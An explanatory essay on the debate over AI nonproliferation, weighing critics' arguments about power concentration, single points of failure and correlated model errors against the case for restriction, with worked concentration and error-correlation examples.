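# Power concentration and single points of failure as arguments against AI nonproliferation

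## What AI nonproliferation is and why critics say it raises risk

AI nonproliferation is a set of policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful artificial intelligence. The name comes from nuclear policy, where governments have worked since the 1960s to keep the number of states with nuclear weapons small. Supporters worry mostly about misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen. Critics reply that the limits create dangers too, because they leave a few firms and governments in charge of a technology everyone else depends on and leave society poorly prepared for when the limits fail.

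A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The leading developers mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who abuse it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that publication ends the developer's control, but thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

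Governments can limit who builds a frontier AI model, by requiring a licence to train one or by withholding the specialised chips that training needs. They can limit who holds the weights, by forbidding developers to publish them or by requiring strong protection against theft. They can also limit who uses a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models, and access to them stopped. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls. Firms also limit use voluntarily, for instance by releasing a model only to selected organisations.

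These limits overlap. A country without chips cannot train a large model or run one for many users, and a ban on publishing weights also prevents universities and small firms from building on them. All these limits slow diffusion, the spread of a capability to more developers and users.

### The case for restriction

Great powers can deter one another because each has a lot to lose, but terrorists are harder to deter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from this difference. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They expect rival states to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that endangers them. They want to directly limit the capabilities of terrorist groups and small pariah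 states, which they call rogue actors, as governments already do by restricting the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Compute security concerns the chips that provide computing power, or "compute". Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for licences identifying the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there. Changes to a chip's built-in software could let it estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut down if someone moved it to the wrong country. Chips suit this treatment because they are physical objects and because compute drives capability. Analyses that Hendrycks and colleagues cite put the correlation between the compute behind a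 model and its benchmark scores above 95%. That figure is good evidence about what it takes to reach the frontier but weaker evidence about what it takes to reach a fixed, dangerous level of skill, which becomes cheaper as methods and hardware improve.

Information security covers model weights and the research ideas behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak weights out of conviction. They think protection against a superpower's spies is implausible, because it would take years and drive out foreign researchers on whom the companies rely (they write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies). They worry less about a rival state stealing weights than about a public release, which nobody can undo. They therefore propose an international red line against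 publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

AI security covers models the public can use. Developers would train a model to refuse help with weapons, filter its inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities, so that a working virologist could get answers that an anonymous new user could not. Government testers would attack these safeguards to find weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing suits AI, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest liability instead, under which a developer would be presumed partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause great harm.

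Supporters of nonproliferation combine refusals, identity checks and chip controls because they don't expect any one of them to be fully effective. But these measures may not be independent. If someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, both the refusals and the identity checks fail, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals and run it without going through a company. Only chip controls would remain, and they would do little against a model that runs on modest hardware.

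Hendrycks and colleagues also say that nonproliferation is not a permanent answer to misuse, but that "it gives time for policymakers to increase societal resilience". Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm and recover, whatever the harm's source. Their critics also want resilience. The two sides disagree about whether restriction allows time to build it or replaces the effort to do so.

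### The case against, premise by premise

The best-known critics are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who was a doctoral student there when they wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will be very large but will arrive over decades, and that people can stay in control throughout. If so, the most important dangers come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and Narayanan and Kapoor tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation. On 21 May 2026, in their newsletter of the same name, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new risks justify extraordinary government action.

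Their argument runs through several premises, and they need separate inspection because a reader can accept some and reject others.

Licences and bans reduce competition and raise concentration, the degree to which a few firms or states supply or control frontier AI. The direction of this effect is hard to dispute, but its size is less clear, because frontier models cost so much to train that few firms would make them under any rules. Concentration counts against a restriction only to the extent that it exceeds what costs and markets would produce without the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies are allowed to build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research needs, and outsiders cannot check or extend the work.

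The next premise is that products running on the same model share its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the model can use it against all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the software monoculture that let worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The result would be correlated failures, which happen together because they share a cause. These would create systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads and impairs a whole sector or society. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense.) This premise depends on the previous one and on what customers would do in an open market. If they would all choose the same two or three models anyway, a restriction changes little.

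The third premise is that society comes to rely on one barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this barrier would fail if someone leaked the weights, if the techniques that keep a model acting as its developer intends stopped working, or if an adversary learned to train such models itself. They think at least some of these shocks are likely because the barrier is weak. Many organisations already share their code, data and training methods. Training costs that shut out a small firm are trivial for a state, and they keep falling. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. Nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. Defenders would point to chips, which are certainly easier to track than ideas. Controls on the models themselves have less precedent in their favour, since export controls on software and data have done far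 worse than controls on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026).

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the barrier delays general access to frontier capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind and the leading companies sell API access widely. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a delay an adaptation buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government that accepts the short delay should use it to build resilience. To get a longer one, they argue, it would have to keep asking for more power, moving from chips to open weights, then to API access, and then to approval of each new release. They ask supporters of strong measures to say where they would stop, and mention restrictions on the movement of researchers as one place the demands might lead.

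More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor say that relying on nonproliferation draws attention away from downstream defences, where an attacker would have to act. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. They can also help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix flaws in their software. If governments neglect these defences because they trust nonproliferation, then when it fails, attackers do more damage than they would have if it had never been tried.

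The evidence for that neglect is thin, though. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that governments have long underinvested in pandemic prevention, and AI restrictions weren't distracting them then. According to the 2026 essay, resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at these. That would explain underinvestment in resilience without nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan do link the two, arguing that restrictions tempt officials because the executive can impose them alone. This is a plausible account of how restriction could replace resilience, but it doesn't show that it does.

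The fourth premise concerns power, and it is the most original part of the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor describe nonproliferation as a mindset as well as a set of laws. They rank the parties who might control an AI system from the most central to the least: governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy the system, and its users. Someone with the nonproliferation mindset places control as centrally as possible, while someone with the resilience mindset usually places it as close to the users as possible. The nonproliferation mindset is therefore not limited to people who draft laws. Developers can show it when they delete a model's knowledge of dual-use subjects (those with both peaceful and harmful applications), stop customers from fine-tuning a model (training it further for their own purposes), or trust a model to enforce company policy over the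 user's judgement.

Other safety measures give an AI system more data, autonomy or reach. A developer might let a chatbot read a user's search history so that it can better judge whether a request is malicious. It might also run large teams of AI agents under its own control, in parallel with ordinary organisations, instead of putting agents to work inside those organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such measures can help to create the powerful, hard-to-control AI they were supposed to prevent. The argument is a good one for these two measures, but it applies less easily to deleting dangerous knowledge, which makes a model less powerful.

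Governments gain power too, and the 2026 essay deals mostly with them. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more of three features it has: it acts on harm that people anticipate but have not yet seen, it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. They rate US chip export controls as a modest step, and voluntary testing of models before release as a small one that could give defenders time to prepare. A regime of licences and open-weight bans would be far more extraordinary. They cite as a warning the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations rolled back those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. They acknowledge that the public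 has accepted some expansions of government power after a new technology appeared, such as FBI surveillance after bombers began using dynamite.

### From the premises to more risk overall

None of the four premises by itself shows that restriction raises total risk, and some simple bookkeeping makes it easier to see what would. Let N be the expected harm from AI with no restriction, H the harm while a restriction holds, B the harm if someone breaches it, b the chance of a breach in the period that matters, and C the harm that added concentration does. The restriction lowers total risk when

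(1 − b) × H + b × B + C < N.

Suppose a breach does as much harm as there would have been without the restriction, so that B equals N. The condition then reduces to C < (1 − b) × (N − H). With invented values of N = 10, H = 4 and C = 1, and a 70% chance of breach, the left side of the full condition is 1.2 + 7 + 1 = 9.2. This is less than 10, so the restriction is worth having even though it will probably be breached. But if governments have neglected their other defences and a breach does harm of 12, the total becomes 1.2 + 8.4 + 1 = 10.6, and the restriction makes things worse. A high chance of breach is therefore not enough to support the critics' conclusion, which also requires neglected defences (B greater than N) or a large harm from concentration.

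Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to put real numbers into this calculation. They regard probabilities of AI catastrophe as guesses, because there is no record of similar events or precise model to base them on, and they note that forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. They instead want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Nonproliferation fails that test if AI is a normal technology. They acknowledge that the opposite policy can fail it too. If AI becomes a superintelligence, a system far beyond human abilities, limiting it to a few actors might be necessary, and promoting open models risks letting such a system loose. The test therefore most clearly favours measures that help in either case, such as early warning systems, better defences and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend wide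 release, but cautiously, and they want governments to be ready to reverse course.

### Three meanings of "single point of failure"

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation "leads to single points of failure". A single point of failure is a component, firm or barrier whose loss brings down everything that depends on it. In this debate the phrase has three different meanings, which people often conflate.

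One point of failure is the supply of AI. If most hospitals in a region run their software on one company's model, a fault or outage at that company affects all of them. Political decisions can also interrupt supply. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that American developers learned from the controls on Anthropic's models that their flagship products "can be suspended with little warning".

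The restriction itself can also be a single point of failure. If it fails, people who would abuse a dangerous capability can get access to it, and unlike an outage, a leak of model weights may be permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan mean this when they call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint".

The remaining risk is control over others. A firm or government that decides who gets frontier AI, and on what terms, can decide badly or selfishly, and the people affected may have nowhere else to get it. This can happen even if the models work perfectly. The worry extends well beyond academic critics. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the world was seeing "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach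 to AI*). However, Guterres wanted governments to govern AI, and some ways of doing that would also concentrate control.

Fixing one of these problems can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A second supplier protects a hospital from an outage, but if both suppliers need a licence from the same ministry, control is as concentrated as before. Tighter security around model weights strengthens the barrier but may also shut out independent researchers. Export controls that keep chips from a hostile state depend heavily on the barrier and barely change the choice of suppliers at home.

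### Where the critics stood in late 2026

By November 2026 the critics' emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. To address risk, they favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" centred on resilience, the most neglected part.

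In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor told policymakers to reject nonproliferation. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote of reducing risk "beyond" nonproliferation and beyond aligning models with human intentions, and they granted that slowing change can gain valuable time. This may be a softer position or only softer wording. Either way, it rests on a forecast that highly capable models will stay widely available. That forecast is partly about policy, since governments could try to prevent wide availability by banning open weights and limiting API access.

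Defenders of restriction have two main replies. The first is that wider access equips more malicious actors, and a single successful attack with a weapon that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen, could be a catastrophe. The second is that a government can watch a handful of developers far more easily than thousands, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge when they explain why nonproliferation appeals to people who expect superintelligence.

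Someone who has to judge a particular restriction can put these questions to it, in this order:

1. How much concentration does it add, beyond what training costs and ordinary competition would produce anyway?
2. Do products that run on the same few models fail together, and would more suppliers change that?
3. What happens to users when a major provider goes down, or when someone switches it off?
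4. How long is the restriction likely to hold, and what shape will other defences be in when someone breaches it?
5. Who gains power if only a few may build frontier models, and who can check them?
6. Does it bind some countries more than others, and what will the less favoured ones do about it?
7. How many more malicious actors would wider access equip, and how much more harm could they do than they can already?
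8. Would an overseer with fewer developers to watch really see more, and have the means to act on it?
9. If only a few providers remain, could rules like those for the largest banks limit the damage when one of them fails?

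## How much a restriction adds to market concentration

The cost of training would limit frontier AI to a few developers even without restrictions, so the concentration argument against a restriction depends on how much concentration it adds. That amount differs a lot between a licence, a chip control and a ban on publishing weights.

### Why so few firms reach the frontier

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several can. A developer pays a very large sum once to train a model, but copying the weights to another server is almost free and each further use costs little. As a hypothetical example, suppose that training costs $1 billion and that processing a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read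 and write, costs $1. A firm that sells a billion batches of a million tokens spends $2 on each. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales spends $11, so the leader can profitably charge a price at which the rival loses money.

Other factors also contribute to market concentration. One company can make models for several uses more cheaply than separate companies could. Early entrants get a lead, which they can maintain if they keep spending on distribution. Chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce. However, Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier.

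The sums have grown since. In November 2026 Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, put the money it had raised at $141 billion. Licensing paperwork is a small obstacle by comparison. But some of this computing will serve customers, so each use costs more than the 2023 account assumed, and the pull towards a single firm is weaker. That may partly explain why the market has several leaders instead of one.

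### The market in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead on revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, calls the frontier "a two-horse race" and puts Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a year) at about $81 billion at the end of October, with OpenAI heading for about $70 billion. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion in July 2026, by which time it had overtaken OpenAI, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. So a concentrated market can still change leaders, at least when the challenger has rich backers.

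Market shares are harder to measure, and the best figures come from investors' surveys that are already about a year old. Menlo Ventures (2025), which has a stake in Anthropic, asked companies in mid-2025 which models they used in production. Anthropic had 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1%. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked about spending instead, and its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share at about 56%. The chief information officers in that survey expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Given 2026 revenue, that forecast looks wrong about the order.

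Many customers buy from more than one supplier. In a panel of about 1,000 companies cited by a16z, around 85% used OpenAI's products and nearly 55% used Anthropic's, so at least about 40% must have used both. These customers can move their spending faster than one would expect from market shares alone.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) listed the top models on a widely used index of test scores on 1 September. The first four were closed and the next four were open-weight. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much.

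How many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, measured hacking skill in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on company networks, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also warns that neither result predicts whether open models will match the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for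 testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3.

The gap looks smaller on general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, has found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first public closed model to reach its score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

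These general estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which would explain some of the difference. Raschka also points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

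The lag before freely copied models match a new capability is roughly how long the leading firms can sell it without a cheap substitute. A restriction that lengthens this lag adds to their market power even if no firm leaves the market.

### A way to measure the change

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Squaring gives large firms more weight. With shares in percent, the index runs from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

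Take four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Now suppose a rule drives out the smallest firm and its customers spread over the others in proportion to their size. The shares become about 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, and the index rises to about 3,580. If all the customers went to the leader instead, it would be 3,800, and if they all went to the third firm, 3,400. For the proportional case there is a short formula. If the index is H and the firm that leaves had a share of s percent, the new index is

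(H − s²) / (1 − s/100)².

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, on mergers, treats a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 points as significant. It presumes that a merger that meets both conditions is unlawful unless the firms can rebut the presumption. The 580-point rise in the example is nearly six times the 100-point threshold. These thresholds apply to mergers, not to regulations, but the guideline mentions similar concerns about a merger that threatens to make a competitor leave.

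Frontier AI scores above 1,800 in both surveys. Menlo's five shares give 2,131 and the chief information officers' forecast gives 3,457, and both figures would be higher if they included the small firms that neither list names. Five firms of equal size would score 2,000, so the frontier should be expected to exceed 1,800 even without restrictions.

Not all of such a rise is due to the restriction. If the smallest firm in the example already had an even chance of closing for lack of money, the rule's expected contribution is about 290 points instead of 580. A serious estimate has to guess how likely vulnerable firms were to close without the rule, and that guess is usually its weakest part.

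### Licences

A licence adds a fixed cost, which favours large firms just as training costs do. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.07% of revenue at a firm with $70 billion and 10% at one with $500 million. The larger firm would hardly notice, but the smaller one might give up. How much a licence adds to concentration therefore depends on the cost of compliance and on how many small firms the licence covers.

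Exempting small developers reduces the concentration that a restriction adds, perhaps to almost nothing, but it is hard to decide who counts as small. Governments often use training compute, which can be a poor way to separate leaders from followers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, though it calls this figure speculative. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, is about 5.8 × 10²⁴, one eleventh as many, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capability index against GPT-5's 150. A licence requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would have covered GPT-5 and exempted Kimi K2.5. That exemption is good for competition, but a government that fears what GPT-5 can do should be almost as worried about Kimi K2.5. Lowering the threshold to cover models like Kimi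 would put the cost of licensing on the very firms that keep the leaders' prices down.

US policy leans towards exempting open models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If the framework affects competition at all, it probably helps the followers a little.

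Licensing can also add concentration through politics. Vipra and Korinek warned that leading firms might lobby for rules that keep rivals out, and that concentration makes it easier for firms to capture their regulators. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson in September 2026 doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. His suspicion is not evidence that any particular rule would shut out a competitor. But an agreement among the leaders would reduce competition without changing anyone's market share, so the index would not measure the loss.

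### Chip controls

US export controls on chips mostly affect firms abroad. Within the US, they may slightly help small developers, because sellers have to find other buyers for the chips they can't export. The effect on concentration could be larger worldwide, because the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese and the US restricts their access to chips.

Raschka's figures give a rough estimate of the effect. If chip controls had stopped Chinese developers from keeping up, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been Ergo, and the open-weight lag would have been 177 days instead of 93, nearly doubling the leaders' head start. This estimate is probably too high for any realistic control, since Chinese developers would slow down before they stopped. So far they have kept up. The US has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, yet the lag AISI measured on hacking shrank between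 2025 and mid-2026. It might have shrunk more without the controls, so they may have added some concentration, but they have not removed these competitors from the market.

### Bans on publishing weights

A weight ban has the most direct effect of the three kinds of restriction because it targets the followers' business model. Meta and DeepSeek, which published weights, together had 10% of usage in Menlo's survey. If they left the market and their customers spread proportionally among the remaining firms, the index would rise from 2,131 to about 2,530. That increase is about four times the merger guideline's threshold for a significant one. The index would rise further if some of the small firms missing from Menlo's list also relied on open weights.

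This figure could be too high for two reasons. Developers might keep selling the same models through an API, as Alibaba already does with some of its models, which would leave the number of suppliers unchanged. A national ban also can't bind foreign publishers, though it could stop domestic companies from lawfully using their models.

Other factors make the estimate too low. Anyone can run a published model, so a ban removes competing hosts as well as competing developers. An index based on spending barely counts a model that companies run on their own machines, because they pay its developer nothing, and it doesn't measure the pressure that a free alternative puts on everyone else's prices. AISI's cost data give some sense of that pressure. On hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost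 $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. After a ban, customers would lose only some of these savings, since there are cheap closed models too. They would also lose what AISI calls a dependable base, a model that no provider can change or withdraw.

Whether such a ban is wise overall depends on misuse as well. As far as competition goes, the critics are right about it.

### Does a high baseline excuse the restriction?

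Defenders of restriction can fairly point out that hundreds of billions of dollars, rather than licensing, made two firms the leaders. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives no estimate of how much nonproliferation would add to a concentration index of 2,131 or 3,457.

The concentration that a restriction adds may still be harmful. Under US merger policy, a rise of more than 100 points in the concentration index triggers a presumption against a merger if the market is highly concentrated or the merged firm would hold more than 30% of it. The same rise therefore counts for more where concentration is already high. Losing the same firm also raises the index more in a concentrated market. If a firm with 2% of sales leaves and its customers spread proportionally among the remaining firms, an index of 3,000 rises by about 120 points, while an index of 1,000 rises by about 37.

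A better defence is that some concentration may be worth having. Vipra and Korinek noted that competition can push developers to release models sooner and spend less on safety, while a firm with fewer rivals may take more account of the risks it creates. If so, some of the concentration the index measures is beneficial. Added concentration still harms users, who have fewer suppliers and pay more, and anyone who relies on this argument has to explain why the remaining firms would spend their extra profits on safety.

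## Whether systems built on the same models fail together

A concentration index depends only on firms' market shares, so it can't show whether their products fail together. If ten companies' models all make the same mistake, a hospital, a bank and a power company will all make it even if they chose three different suppliers. Critics say that restriction creates a monoculture, in which many users or products rely on the same or closely related models. How much restriction adds to this problem depends on how similar the models would be without it.

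### The Windows precedent

The worry that systems built on the same models will fail together comes from computer security. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products put everyone's security at risk. A month earlier, the Blaster worm had spread through a flaw in Windows. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without users' help, and it can keep spreading only if the next machine has the same flaw. Suppose an infected computer attacks 20 others before someone cleans it. If 90% of them have the flaw, it infects 18, and each of those infects 18 more. If 4% have it, it infects 0.8 on average and the outbreak dies out. In this example, diversity stops the worm completely only if the vulnerable system runs on fewer than 5% of machines.

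In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg objected that any popular system attracts attackers, so a successful rival to Windows would also have become a target. He had a point. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of falling to an attack in a given year, independently of the others. If everyone uses one system, there is a 10% chance that everyone's system fails. If users spread evenly over five systems, the chance that at least one fails is 41%, and the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. On average, 10% of users suffer either way. Diversity replaces rare total failures with more frequent partial ones. This is worthwhile when people whose systems still work can help the others, as when ambulances drive to the next hospital, but it gains much less when each user's loss is separate.

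Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after co-writing the report, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code, making it harder for an attack that worked on one computer to work on the next. Geer felt vindicated. But the monopolist itself had introduced this diversity, so defenders of restriction could hope that a few AI developers would do something similar.

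### How a better shared algorithm can leave its users worse off

Monoculture can also do harm without an attack. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one that both can use. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that each firm can do better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire weaker candidates than if each had used its own.

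In an invented example, one candidate is excellent and the others are mediocre. A firm's own algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 70% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 85% of the time. Otherwise, each algorithm ranks that candidate last.

| Algorithms in use | Firm 1 hires the excellent candidate | Firm 2 does | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
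| Firm 1 uses the shared one, Firm 2 its own | 55.25% | 40.25% | 95.5% |
| Both use the shared one | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm 1 gains by switching to the shared algorithm. Firm 2 then gains a little by switching too, from 40.25% to 42.5%, but both firms end up worse off than before either switched. The shared algorithm gives the firm that picks second the same faulty list its rival used, whereas a separate algorithm would give it a fresh chance to notice someone its rival overlooked.

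*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that the loss is limited. In this kind of market, however many firms and sources of advice there are, the best possible result is never more than about twice as good as the result when each firm chooses selfishly. In the example the ratio is 95.5 to 85, or about 1.12. That is fairly reassuring about hiring, but the limit applies to the average quality of ordinary decisions, and someone who runs a power grid is more worried about every system failing at once.

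### What a second supplier is worth

How much extra suppliers help depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Suppose N models each make errors with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Let ρ be the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. The variance of the average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

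This comes from adding the N variances to the N(N − 1) pairwise covariances, each equal to ρσ², and dividing the sum by N². As the number of models N grows, the part divided by N shrinks towards zero, while the other part, ρσ², stays the same.

If each model's error has variance σ² = 1 and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, a restriction that leaves two models where there would have been ten raises the variance of their average error. With strongly correlated errors (ρ = 0.5), the variance rises by about a third, from 0.55 to 0.75. With weakly correlated errors (ρ = 0.1), it nearly triples, from 0.19 to 0.55. So the monoculture argument against a restriction is strongest if the models would otherwise have erred separately, because the restriction then removes more diversity.

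The average error matters in a financial market, where many traders' mistakes add up in one price, but a hospital that uses one model to check another cares about how often both fail on the same patient. If each model fails on a share p of cases and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail on p² + ρp(1 − p) of cases. For p = 1%, that is 0.01% of cases if the failures are unrelated, about 0.11% if ρ is 0.1 and about 0.5% if ρ is 0.5. The second model therefore catches almost 90% of the first one's failures when ρ is 0.1, but only about half when ρ is 0.5.

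### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard hosted by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on a Stanford leaderboard. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the pair chose the same wrong answer. On the Stanford questions, which have three wrong answers each, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On the Hugging Face questions, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for guessing.

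More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On the Stanford questions, a pair of models that were both one standard deviation better than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Among the Hugging Face models, whose weights are published, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, while the same advantage in accuracy added about 5. Some pairs made almost identical mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying from both would have done little to spread a customer's risk.

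Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose independently, the figure would be about 0.3%. With 20 different models it was around 20%. Using different models therefore helped a lot but fell far short of independence, although some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable. Greater diversity also meant worse choices. Judged against human ratings, the firms did best if each used a company's latest model, even though the latest models share more mistakes than models picked at random.

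*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a serious objection to these results. Garg had worked on the original study, and Raghavan on the 2021 theorem. Models could agree on wrong answers because some questions are hard, even if they hadn't influenced each other or learned the same bad habits. The paper reanalysed the same two leaderboards using item response theory, a statistical method from exam research that separates how hard a question is from how able the person answering it is. After allowing for difficulty, most of the excess agreement among the Stanford models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

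But the correction can also hide a monoculture, because questions that fall in a blind spot shared by every model in the sample look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they could not distinguish the correlation between them from noise, and it returned as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the Stanford models really err independently. But the Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which matched the models' developers more closely than their accuracy or the subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists there.

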